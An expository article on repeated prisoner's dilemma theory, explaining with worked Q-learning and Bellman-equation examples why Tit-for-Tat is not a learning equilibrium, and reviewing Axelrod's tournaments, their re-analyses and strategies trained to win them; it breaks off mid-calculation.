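# Why Tit-for-Tat Is Not a Stable Outcome of Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Games

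## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how a program learns to play it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same pair plays many rounds, cooperating can raise a player's total score. Tit-for-Tat, the best-known strategy for achieving cooperation, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, 2015).

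Two programs that remember one round and keep improving against each other do not settle on Tit-for-Tat. Usui and Ueda (2021) proved this in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, and Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, found the same for two players who learn at the same time. This happens because of states of the game that two Tit-for-Tat players reach only if one of them makes a mistake.

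### The game and its payoffs

The game is older than its name. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times in succession, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The story about two prisoners, with jail sentences for payoffs, came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to psychologists. Four letters stand for the payoffs, and the usual numbers are those of Axelrod's tournaments:

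| A player's own payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. In a single round, both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

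Most papers on the repeated game add a second condition, that 2R exceeds T + S. Two cooperators share 6 points a round, while two players who take turns exploiting each other share 5, or 2.5 each on average. Two Tit-for-Tat players take turns in this way once one of them defects by mistake, so the condition determines whether they would be better off returning to mutual cooperation.

Payoffs from later rounds usually count for less. A payoff one round away is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, a payoff two rounds away by γ², and so on. A steady payoff of x per round then adds up to x/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, endless mutual cooperation is worth 30 and endless mutual defection 10.

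We can read γ as a player's patience or as the probability that the game continues after each round. On the first reading, a payoff of 3 that arrives ten rounds from now is worth about 1 today at γ = 0.9 and almost nothing at γ = 0.5. On the second, a game with γ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average, and a player who cares only about the expected total payoff should weigh future payoffs exactly as a patient player with the same γ would.

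### Strategies that remember one round

After any round the game is in one of four states, which a player writes with its own move first: CC, CD, DC or DD. A player in state CD has just cooperated with a defector. The other player, looking at the same round, is in state DC. (Some papers keep player 1's move first for both players. Usui and Ueda do, so Tit-for-Tat in player 2's hands appears in their appendix as C, C, D, D, which looks wrong until one notices the convention.)

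A memory-one strategy chooses the next move from this state alone. If it never randomises, it is just a list of four moves, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such lists. Five of them matter here:

| Last round (own move, other's move) | Tit-for-Tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim | Always-defect | Always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | C | C | D | C |
| CD | D | D | D | D | C |
| DC | C | D | D | D | C |
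| DD | D | C | D | D | C |

Win-stay, lose-shift, which some papers call Pavlov, repeats its move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). Grim cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so a single defection by either side ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-Tat and Grim differ in only one of the four rows, DC, where the player has just defected against a cooperator. Tit-for-Tat then returns to cooperation, while Grim keeps defecting.

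Limiting memory to one round is a severe restriction, but it leaves only 16 deterministic strategies, few enough to solve the game completely by checking each case. With two rounds of memory there are 65,536, too many to check this way, as Ueda (2021) notes in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*.

A complete strategy also needs a first move, since no round comes before the first. The learning papers mostly treat this as a detail of the set-up. *Kant-Q* (2026), for example, uses the tournament payoffs and γ = 0.9 in its experiments, and starts play as though both players had just cooperated.

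### Q-learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. Q-learning is one of its simplest methods, and for this game it needs only a table of eight numbers, one for cooperating and one for defecting in each of the four states. Each number is a Q-value, the learner's current estimate of the total discounted payoff from making that move in that state and playing as well as possible afterwards. The learner starts with no information about the payoffs and no model of the other player. Usui and Ueda initially set all eight Q-values to zero.

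In each round the learner looks up the row for the current state and usually makes the move with the higher Q-value. It collects its payoff, and the two moves together create the next state. Then it corrects a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the move it made:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the old state, a the move, r the payoff from the round and s′ the new state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the larger of the two entries in the row for s′, and γ is the discount factor from before. The bracket measures the gap between the old entry and the value this round suggests. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the learner closes. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a small α as keeping more of the old experience.

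Suppose α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. Both players cooperated in the last round, so the state is CC, and the learner's entry for defecting in that state is 20. The learner now defects while the other player cooperates, so its payoff is 5 and the new state is DC. If the entries for DC are 24 for cooperating and 22 for defecting, the new estimate of the value of defecting in CC is 5 + 0.9 × 24 = 26.6, which is 6.6 more than the old entry. The learner raises the entry by a fifth of that difference, to 20 + 0.2 × 6.6 = 21.32. The other seven entries do not change.

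The other player's strategy appears nowhere in the formula. It affects the table only through the payoffs that arrive and the states that follow.

A learner that always made its higher-rated move might never discover that it had underrated the other one. The learner therefore explores by picking a move at random with a small probability ε, called the exploration rate. Exploration takes it into states that its preferred moves would avoid. In Usui and Ueda's version, the random pick can be the preferred move, so ε = 0.01 produces the lower-rated move about once in two hundred rounds. *Kant-Q* explores far more, with ε = 0.5 for 300,000 steps.

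An experiment by Usui and Ueda with slightly different payoffs (T = 6, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0) shows how much this matters. A Q-learner played against a fixed Grim player with γ = 0.2, which makes the learner very impatient. Always-defect is then the best reply, since defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 6.25 and cooperating only 5.25. The program learned to play Grim instead. Its first defection set off permanent defection by the Grim player, so play never returned to the state CC, and the entry for defecting in CC received exactly one update. Starting from zero with α = 0.2, one update raises that entry to 1.2, far below 6.25. When Usui and Ueda let the Grim player make the wrong move one time in a hundred, mutual cooperation could start again, the entry received more updates, and the learner switched to always-defect, as the theory predicts. The learner's own exploration was not enough,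 because both players must cooperate to return to CC.

### The equation behind the table

If the other player's strategy stays fixed, there is one correct set of eight Q-values, and the Bellman optimality equation picks it out. In words, the value of a move in a given state is the payoff it brings now, plus γ times the value of the best move in the state that follows. For an opponent who makes move b in state s, this is

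Q(s, a) = r(a, b) + γ max Q(ab, a′)

where r(a, b) is the learner's payoff when it plays a against b, and ab is the state that those two moves create. Against an opponent who randomises, the right-hand side becomes an average over the opponent's possible moves.

Always-defect is the easiest opponent to solve for. With γ = 0.9, defecting in any state earns 1 now and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 10. Cooperating once and then defecting earns 0 now and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from later rounds. Each of the four rows of the correct table therefore has 9 for cooperating and 10 for defecting, so the best reply to this opponent is to defect every round.

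There is never more than one solution. Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives the standard reason in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* Putting any two guesses at the values through the right-hand side reduces the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated passes drive every guess to the same answer. The Q-learning update moves one entry at a time part of the way towards the right-hand side. It reaches the correct values if the learner tries every move in every state infinitely often. Where chance affects the outcomes, the learning rate must also shrink at a suitable pace.

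The equation has to hold in all four states, even if play rarely reaches some of them. A learner that has solved it makes the best available move in every row of its table.

### Three kinds of equilibrium

Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing strategy alone. In Garrido-Merchán's reinforcement learning version, freezing either player and letting the other run one more step of improvement changes nothing. In a repeated game, the condition concerns only what the players earn in total from the first round onwards. How a strategy would act in situations that never arise doesn't affect that total, as long as the other player still can't gain by deviating.

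Patient Tit-for-Tat players meet this condition. Against Tit-for-Tat, steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − γ). The most tempting alternative is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0, ..., or 5/(1 − γ²) in total. By Garrido-Merchán's figures, alternating earns more than cooperating at γ = 0.6 (7.81 against 7.5) and less at γ = 0.8 (13.89 against 15). The two earn the same at γ = 2/3. At or above that value, Tit-for-Tat is a best response to itself along the path that play takes, and a pair of Tit-for-Tat players is a Nash equilibrium.

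Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter condition. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* defines it as requiring that neither player has an incentive to deviate after any previous history of play, which includes histories that arise only by mistake. Tit-for-Tat does not meet this condition. After one mistaken defection, two Tit-for-Tat players take turns defecting, one defecting while the other cooperates, until somebody breaks the pattern. With γ = 0.9 and the tournament payoffs, the player who has just suffered the defection would do better by cooperating than by retaliating.

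Subgame perfection alone is little help in predicting whether players will cooperate. Garrido-Merchán stresses the folk theorem, a classic result that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than 1. The possible outcomes include mutual cooperation and others in which one player does much better than the other. A prediction therefore depends on which equilibria a particular learning method can maintain.

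The third concept, a learning equilibrium, is a pair of strategies in which each prescribes the best move against the other in every state, so further learning changes neither. Ueda calls it a mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium. It differs from Nash equilibrium because, as Ueda points out, its definition leaves out the first move and compares Q-values even in states the pair never visits. Geng and colleagues add that the pair is stable if the prescribed move is strictly better than the alternative in every state, meaning that the learning process returns to the pair after a small disturbance of the Q-values.

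Usui and Ueda expected their learning equilibrium to be a weaker concept than subgame perfection, because subgame perfection considers histories of any length and their learners look back only one round. For memory-one strategies, the difference seems to me to matter little in practice. A learner gains nothing by remembering more than the last round if its opponent reacts only to that round, and Ueda later proved that equilibria among players with short memories remain equilibria when both may learn strategies with longer ones. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) also shows that the three symmetric memory-one pairs that pass the learning test are all subgame-perfect.

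Tit-for-Tat is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game when the players are patient. This is consistent with learners abandoning it, because a learner uses a table with a row for every state, and exploration keeps sending it to rows where the Tit-for-Tat move is a bad choice.

### When the other player learns too

The convergence result for Q-learning assumes that the other player's strategy is fixed. To the learner, the other player is part of the environment that turns its moves into payoffs and new states. If the other player is also learning, that environment changes while the learner is still gathering data on it.

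The changes can be large. For a learner with γ = 0.9 in state CC, facing Grim, defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, because permanent defection follows, and cooperating is worth 30. If the other player then learns to always cooperate instead of playing Grim, defecting in CC becomes worth 50 and cooperating 48. The rules and payoffs are the same, but the correct entry for defecting has more than tripled, and defecting is now the better move. What the learner recorded about defecting in CC came from playing against Grim and no longer applies. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that treating the other player as part of a fixed environment is exactly right while that player is frozen, but false by construction when both learn at once.

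Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, give each player its own table. Each player has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 possible pairs. At any moment, the other player's current strategy defines each learner's environment and the best response to it. When the two entries in one row of a player's table change order, that player's strategy changes, and so does the other player's environment. Because Meylahn and Schäfer keep the exploration rate constant, the learners never settle permanently, so the study measures the share of time they spend on each pair of strategies.

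Usui and Ueda have the players take turns learning, so that each faces a fixed opponent and the Bellman equation applies in full. Player 1 learns until its Q-values converge, then player 2 learns against the resulting strategy, and so on. A pair of strategies at which both players stop changing is a learning equilibrium. Bertrand and colleagues instead simplify the problem by having both players act from one shared Q-table, each reading the last round from its own side.

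Learning in turns is a less realistic model of two programs in a market or on a network than simultaneous learning, but it is enough to rule strategies out. If some move in a pair of strategies is worse than the alternative, the Q-values of at least one simultaneous learner drift towards the better move even while neither strategy changes, provided that exploration keeps leading back to that state. Which of the remaining pairs two simultaneous learners end up with is harder to determine and depends on the starting values, the learning rate and the amount of exploration.

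## Axelrod's tournaments and the programs later trained to win them

Tit-for-Tat owes its reputation to two computer tournaments. In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for the repeated game, and he received fourteen entries. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose its moves at random. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points. In a match, two programs that cooperated in every round earned 600 points each, and two that defected in every round earned 200 each.

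Tit-for-Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and came first, with an average of 504 points per match. (Amnon Rapoport, who led the 2015 re-analysis of the tournament, is a different person.) Axelrod then circulated the results and asked for new entries. He received sixty-two from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) points out that these entrants knew what had worked in the first round and could design their programs accordingly. Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit-for-Tat again, and it won again.

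Players in the first tournament knew that round 200 was the last, so they could defect at the end without fear of retaliation. Axelrod changed only this rule for the second tournament, announcing that each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last. If γ is the probability that the game continues, it was about 0.997, far above the 2/3 at which steady cooperation becomes a best response to Tit-for-Tat. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair. The original article lists only four of them, but Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, worked out the fifth from the reported average of 151 rounds. The full set is probably 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308.

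Axelrod attributed Tit-for-Tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". A nice program is never the first to defect. A retaliatory one answers a defection with a defection, which makes exploiting it unprofitable, and a forgiving one goes back to cooperating once the other player does. A clear program follows a rule that the other player can easily work out, so that player can see that it does better by cooperating. The first tournament strongly supported niceness. The top eight programs were all nice, if we disregard defections in the last few rounds, and averaged between 472 and 504 points. The best of the others averaged 401.

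### What the score measured

A program's result in these tournaments was its average score over a list of opponents. If V(i, j) stands for the points that program i earns in its match with program j, and there are n opponents, then

score(i) = [V(i, 1) + V(i, 2) + ... + V(i, n)] / n

People wrote the opponents beforehand, and nothing that happened in a match changed their code. The tournaments therefore established only that Tit-for-Tat had the highest average score against two particular collections of programs. Adding or removing an opponent changes the other programs' average scores and can change the winner, even if those programs play as before.

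Tit-for-Tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any opponent in a match. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so the other player can defect at most once more than Tit-for-Tat does, and only by defecting in the final round. That extra defection is worth 5 points. In the score table that Rapoport and colleagues reprint, Tit-for-Tat loses several matches by exactly this margin, for example by 225 to 230 against Joss, a variant of Tit-for-Tat that occasionally defects without provocation. Tit-for-Tat won the tournaments because it and its partners scored highly in many matches, and it never fell far behind in the rest.

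The top eight programs in the first tournament were all nice, so they cooperated with each other and earned about 600 points in each of those matches. Their order depended on their matches with the other seven programs, mainly Downing and Graaskamp. Axelrod called these two "kingmakers" because they largely determined which program came first, though they finished tenth and ninth themselves.

| Program (rank) | Average | Against Downing | Against Graaskamp | Against the random program |
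|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat (1) | 504 | 597 | 597 | 441 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi (2) | 500 | 601 | 310 | 573 |
| Nydegger (3) | 486 | 158 | 433 | 464 |
| Friedman (7) | 473 | 207 | 307 | 598 |

During each match, Downing estimated how often the other player cooperated after Downing cooperated and after Downing defected. It then chose the moves that would earn the most points against a player that cooperated at those rates. At the start, it assumed that its moves did not affect the other player's, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-Tat punished these defections and rewarded cooperation, so Downing soon estimated that it would earn more by cooperating. Six of the other seven nice programs reacted in ways that led to long runs of defection, and earned between 158 and 309 points against Downing.

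Based on the published scores, Nydegger's program would have won without Downing, with an average of 509. Tit-for-Tat would have averaged 498, and the other six nice programs between 492 and 498.

Friedman's program plays the Grim strategy. It did much better than Tit-for-Tat against the random program, because it was soon defecting in every round and collected 5 points whenever the random program cooperated. Tit-for-Tat kept returning to cooperation, although the random program did not respond to its moves. Against Downing, which adapted to its opponent's moves, permanent retaliation lowered Grim's score by almost 400 points. A field with more random programs and fewer adaptive ones would have favoured Grim.

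Axelrod also found that Tit-for-Tat was not the best entry even for the first tournament. A more forgiving rule, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, would have won. Axelrod had sent this rule to the contestants as a sample program to show them how to submit an entry.

### Changing the format

Rapoport and colleagues kept the match scores from the first tournament but chose the winner differently. They divided the fifteen programs, including the random one, into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways. The best scorer in each group went on to a final, where total points again decided the winner. Tit-for-Tat won 11% of these two-stage tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and the program that originally came sixth won about 25%.

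Tit-for-Tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42% of the regroupings, but won only about a quarter of its finals. By then, the kingmakers, weaker programs that largely determine the ranking of the top ones, had usually been eliminated. Nice programs won 99.7% of the tournaments, and when three of them met in a final, they cooperated almost throughout. They finished only a few points apart, because some of the "nice" programs were written to defect in the last rounds of a match whose length was known.

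In one final that Rapoport and colleagues describe, the published scores add up to 1,796 points for the sixth-ranked program and 1,795 each for Tit-for-Tat and Nydegger's program. The 11% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well Tit-for-Tat sustains cooperation. It is better evidence that Tit-for-Tat's first place depended on weaker programs in the field, which the two-stage format mostly removes before the final.

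The re-analysis also ranks the programs by the number of matches they won. Tit-for-Tat then comes last with zero wins, and the program with the most wins, twelve, is one that came eleventh on points. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and occasional random errors, wins and points were negatively correlated (−0.45). Most sports tournaments count wins, as Rapoport and colleagues note, but this is a poor criterion for the prisoner's dilemma because a player who always defects can never score less than its opponent. Counting wins therefore removes the reason to cooperate. Total points are a better criterion because they correspond to what a player in the repeated game is supposed to maximise.

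Their more serious point is that Axelrod used only one of the many sets of payoffs that satisfy the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. Rapoport and colleagues suggest trying T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200, and conjecture that Tit-for-Tat might not win. With those payoffs, an opponent that defects in the final round finishes 400 points ahead of Tit-for-Tat, while cooperating throughout a 200-round match earns only 200. A deficit that hardly matters with Axelrod's payoffs could decide the ranking with these. They also cite simulations by Kretz, in which different payoffs produced different winners.

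### Rerunning the second tournament

Nobody can repeat the first tournament exactly, since its code is lost, but the entries to the second survive in a single file of Fortran code. Knight and colleagues made this code run on modern computers with minimal changes and connected it to a current software library for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so they did not have to guess from written descriptions how any entry worked. Because some programs make random choices, they ran the tournament 25,000 times, where Axelrod had reported a single run with five matches per pair.

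Tit-for-Tat won about 63% of the reruns and had the highest average score, 2.878 points per round. Otto Borufsen's program, which originally placed third, averaged 2.861 and won about 31%. Tit-for-Tat was therefore the most likely winner of the original tournament, but different random numbers could easily have produced another.

Borufsen's program normally played much like Tit-for-Tat. It also had ways to escape from mutual defection and from alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it checked whether its opponent seemed to be choosing at random or mostly defecting, and if so, it switched to defecting. These additions helped it little in the original tournament, where most opponents were cooperative.

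The rest of the ranking was fairly close to the original. Forty of the 63 programs (the entries and the random program) changed places, most by one to three positions. Among the leaders, Danny Champion's program moved the most, falling from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found that its code did not reset a count of the other player's cooperative moves after each match, and they used a corrected version. It is unclear whether the error affected the 1980 results.

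On average, programs in the field cooperated in 75% of rounds, and the best ones cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Many entrants had read about Tit-for-Tat's first victory and designed programs that resembled it or worked well with it, so Tit-for-Tat had many partners with which to earn 3 points a round.

Knight and colleagues then asked what would have happened if a few more people had entered. They took 209 strategies from the modern library and added every possible group of one, two, three or four to the original field, using recorded match results to calculate the winners of more than 78 million tournaments. Tit-for-Tat won about 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. This makes it hard to beat, but even the fields with four newcomers still included 63 of the original programs. Knight (2025) wrote in a blog post with the same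 title as the paper that "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

Tit-for-Tat fell to fourth when Knight and colleagues made a larger change to the field, adding all the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin. Generous Tit-for-Tat, which forgives a third of defections, came third, and another generous strategy won.

Noise changed the ranking much more. Knight and colleagues gave each move in the original field a 1% chance of flipping to its opposite, and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly less than the average program, while Tit-for-Tat cooperated in 70%. Borufsen's program dropped to tenth but still finished ahead of Tit-for-Tat. Tit-for-Tat handles errors badly because, when two copies play each other, one slip makes them take turns defecting. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test is a little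 unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have made their programs more forgiving if they had been told to expect errors.

### Programs trained against a fixed field

If a program's tournament score depends on its opponents, a computer can search for a program that scores well against them. Axelrod (1987) did this in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on biological evolution. Each candidate strategy's move depended on the previous three rounds, which have 64 possible histories. It therefore had 64 "genes" specifying whether to cooperate or defect after each history, and six more that supplied an imaginary history for the opening moves. This gives 2⁷⁰ possible strings of genes, too many to test one by one.

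The candidates played against eight programs from the second tournament. Axelrod chose these eight because a program's scores against them accounted for 98% of the variance in its score against the full field. Each run started with twenty random strategies and lasted fifty generations. In each generation, all twenty strategies played the eight programs, and the higher scorers produced more offspring. Each offspring combined parts of two parents' gene strings, with an occasional random change.

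In most of the forty runs, the evolved strategies made the same choice as Tit-for-Tat 95% of the time and scored about as well. In eleven runs, however, the typical strategy did substantially better, scoring at least 450 points compared with Tit-for-Tat's 428. These strategies always defected in the first round and sometimes in the second, then used the other player's response to decide what to do next. They returned to cooperation with most representatives but exploited one, gaining more from it than they lost through reduced cooperation with two others.

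No entrant had managed to write such a program. It succeeded by breaking the rule that had separated the best entries in the first tournament from the rest. But Axelrod declined to call the evolved strategies better than Tit-for-Tat, because they had adapted to eight opponents in fixed proportions and would probably do worse against a different mix. If low-scoring opponents were eliminated, the evolved strategies would also drive out the program they exploited.

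Thirty years later, Harper, Knight and colleagues applied the same idea to a much larger field in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). They trained programs against strategies from the modern library, then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. Trained programs took the top eleven places, and Tit-for-Tat never won.

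The winner was a lookup table with 64 entries, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Each entry specified the program's next move. Other successful programs were small neural networks or finite-state machines, which keep track of a match by moving between a limited number of internal states. The form of the program seemed to matter little as long as it could use information from more than the last round.

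Harper and colleagues trained most of these programs with an evolutionary algorithm much like Axelrod's. It kept forty candidates, scored each against the field over many matches, carried the best ten into the next generation and filled the other places with altered and recombined versions. It ran for 500 generations by default. For lookup tables that contain probabilities instead of fixed moves, they used a particle swarm, which repeatedly shifts each candidate's settings towards the best that the candidate and the rest of the swarm have found so far.

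The title calls this reinforcement learning, which is accurate in a broad sense because scores guide the search. But unlike Q-learning, evolutionary search and particle swarms evaluate a whole strategy by its total score over many complete matches, without estimating the value of any single move. The finished programs also do not learn during the tournament.

Axelrod noticed that genes controlling a strategy's move after rare histories of play had hardly any effect on its score and could become universal in a population just because successful ancestors happened to carry them. A Q-learner that keeps exploring may correct a bad choice in these situations that an evolutionary search would not fix.

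### How the trained programs treat weak opponents

The best trained programs in Harper and colleagues are nice in Axelrod's sense. They never defect first, and they cooperate fully with other strong programs. They differ from Tit-for-Tat in what they do after an opponent has defected, and a trained strategy with only one round of memory shows this clearly. It came tenth, ahead of every strategy in the field that people had designed. Its probabilities of cooperating were:

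| Last round (own move, other's move) | Trained strategy | Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 |
| CD | 0.52 | 0 |
| DC | 0 | 1 |
| DD | 0.12 | 0 |

Suppose the opponent defects once and then always cooperates. Tit-for-Tat defects once in return and then resumes cooperating. The trained strategy responds to the defection by cooperating about half the time. Otherwise it defects, which puts it in state DC, where it never cooperates, so it defects for the rest of the match and earns 5 points per round. It doesn't exploit an opponent that has never defected, because it always cooperates after mutual cooperation.

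Harper and colleagues trained a deterministic strategy with one round of memory and got Grim. Like the strategy with probabilities, Grim defects in state DC, so training against this field favoured continuing to defect against a cooperator in both cases. The strategy with probabilities was, however, more forgiving than Grim after CD and DD.

The top programs exploited opponents in this way only selectively, and they did not win many of their matches. Always-defect won about 162 out of 175 matches, among the most of any program. None of the fifteen programs with the most wins was among the fifteen with the highest scores.

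Even a very successful trained program can depend on details of its training. In a second tournament, Harper and colleagues reversed each move with a probability of 5%. A strategy that people had designed to distinguish accidents from deliberate defections came first, followed by two programs trained with noise. The 64-entry table that had won the tournament without noise did not finish in the top fifteen. Harper and colleagues caution that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. The trained programs also had the advantage of facing many of the same opponents from training in the tournament. "Dominant" in the title therefore means successful against this collection, rather than best whatever the other player does, as it would in game theory.

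Knight and colleagues later put the trained programs, the rest of the modern library and the original entries into one tournament of 272 strategies. The 64-entry table won again, with 2.802 points per round. Trained programs took eleven of the top sixteen places, including first and second. People had designed the other five, including a more elaborate version of Tit-for-Tat that came third. The best entry from Axelrod's tournament, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth, so Tit-for-Tat itself finished lower.

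Here too the leaders cooperated with each other and much less with programs further down. Knight and colleagues attribute part of the leaders' success to exploiting weaker strategies. The average program cooperated in 63% of rounds, compared with 75% in the original tournament. Returning to cooperation puts Tit-for-Tat at a disadvantage in a field with more programs to exploit and fewer reliable partners. Some of the old entries did better once errors were possible, and the highest-ranked came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%.

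### Fixed opponents and opponents that learn

All these training methods rely on a fixed field of opponents. Each candidate strategy then has a definite average score, apart from random variation, and an improvement found in one generation is still an improvement in the next. The program exploited in Axelrod's eleven successful runs made the same mistake in all fifty generations. If it had been able to learn, it could have stopped cooperating with strategies that took advantage of it, and their extra points would have disappeared.

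A fixed opponent can be complex. Downing changed its moves during a match as it gathered information about the other player, but its rule for changing them stayed the same, and it started every match with the same assumptions. A search can take that rule into account, just as it can Tit-for-Tat's.

Q-learning can also work against opponents that don't learn. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, published in 2025, describes learners with Q-tables trained against classic and other hand-made strategies. The learners aimed both to earn a high payoff and to do better than their opponents. They arrived at a reciprocal strategy with two rounds of memory that earned more than nearly all the strategies in the study. The choice between Q-learning and evolutionary search is therefore separate from whether the opponent is also learning.

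In ten further runs in the same 1987 work, Axelrod had the twenty evolving strategies play each other instead of the eight representatives, so they had to adapt to what he called "a moving target". Cooperation declined at first because few of the random starting strategies responded to what the other player did, and defection scores highest against an unresponsive player. In the typical run, the trend reversed after ten or twenty generations. Some strategies had begun to reciprocate cooperation, and they did well with each other without letting defectors exploit them for long. Average scores rose again as these strategies spread.

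*The Exploitation of Cooperation in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* used the same arrangement, which it likened to an arms race. It also tested whether the evolved strategies could cope with opponents from outside their own population, a test that is necessary when the field of opponents changes.

Reciprocity can thus emerge without a fixed set of opponents, but these experiments still differ from two learners playing only each other. Each strategy in Axelrod's population met nineteen others, so a change in one altered only a small part of what the others faced. With only two learners, a change in one's strategy changes the other's entire environment.

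## Tit-for-Tat against a learning opponent

Consider two players who both use Tit-for-Tat, where one starts to learn while the other's strategy stays fixed. Tit-for-Tat is a learning equilibrium only if it makes the learner's best move in all four states. Two of its four moves are wrong unless the payoffs and discount factor happen to satisfy one particular relationship. Usui and Ueda proved that Tit-for-Tat fails by working through the Bellman equation for each of the sixteen memory-one strategies, but the main argument can be explained without algebra.

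### Why Tit-for-Tat is not the best reply to itself

The fixed player copies, so its next move is whatever the learner did in the last round. Its own last move makes no difference.

| State (learner's move first) | Fixed player's next move | Move Tit-for-Tat prescribes for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| CC | C | C |
| CD | C | D |
| DC | D | C |
| DD | D | D |

For the learner, CC and CD are therefore equivalent. In both states it cooperated in the last round, so the other player is about to cooperate, and a given move brings the same payoff and leads to the same next state. Each move has the same value in CC as in CD, so whichever move is better in one state is also better in the other. The same reasoning applies to DC and DD, where the other player is about to defect.

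Tit-for-Tat prescribes different moves within each pair of states. It cooperates after CC but defects after CD, and it cooperates after DC but defects after DD. In each pair, one of the two moves must be wrong unless cooperating and defecting are worth exactly the same. Tit-for-Tat can therefore be a best response to itself only if the learner is indifferent between its two moves in every state.

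Usui and Ueda show this by contradiction. They assume that Tit-for-Tat is the best strategy in every state and solve for the Q-values. If so, cooperating must be better than defecting in CC and worse in CD, but in the solution each action has the same Q-value in both states.

The best response to Tit-for-Tat depends only on the learner's own last move, which leaves four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, repeat the last move, or switch every round. Usui and Ueda found that each of the four is the best response for some combination of payoffs and discount factor.

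A learner gains nothing from having a longer memory than its opponent. Suppose the learner remembers ten rounds and the opponent reacts only to the last one. The next round's payoff depends on both players' moves, and the opponent's move depends only on the last round. After the next round, the learner's memory will drop the oldest of its ten rounds to make room for the new one. The oldest round therefore cannot affect the value of any move, and the learner can do equally well remembering nine rounds. Ueda repeats this step until the learner's memory is as short as its opponent's.

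If both players remember two rounds, they can use more elaborate versions of Tit-for-Tat. Ueda considers one that usually copies the other player's last move but does the opposite after certain histories. Two copies of it return to mutual cooperation three rounds after a slip, so it fixes Tit-for-Tat's best-known weakness. But it is still not a learning equilibrium, for much the same reason as Tit-for-Tat. After mutual defection, it cooperates if the round before was CC and defects if the round before was CD. The other copy cooperates in both cases, so the player faces the same prospects after either history, and the same move should be best.

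### The best response at different discount factors

To find out which moves are wrong, we need the payoffs. Let V(C) be the most the learner can earn from now on if it cooperated in the last round, and V(D) the most it can earn if it defected. With the tournament payoffs, its options are:

| Learner's last move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 + γV(C) | 5 + γV(D) |
| D | 0 + γV(C) | 1 + γV(D) |

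Defecting earns the learner 2 more in the current round if the other player is about to cooperate, and 1 more if the other player is about to defect. Cooperating makes the other player cooperate in the next round, which raises the learner's discounted return by γ[V(C) − V(D)]. The learner should cooperate whenever this increase exceeds the immediate gain from defecting.

At γ = 0.9, a learner that always cooperates earns 30 if it cooperated in the last round. If it defected, it first has to accept a payoff of 0 and then earns 3 per round, for a total of 0.9 × 30 = 27. The future benefit of cooperating is therefore 0.9 × (30 − 27) = 2.7, more than either gain from defecting. The values of the individual moves are:

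| Learner's last move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| C | 30 | 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3 |
| D | 27 | 1 + 0.9 × 27 = 25.3 |

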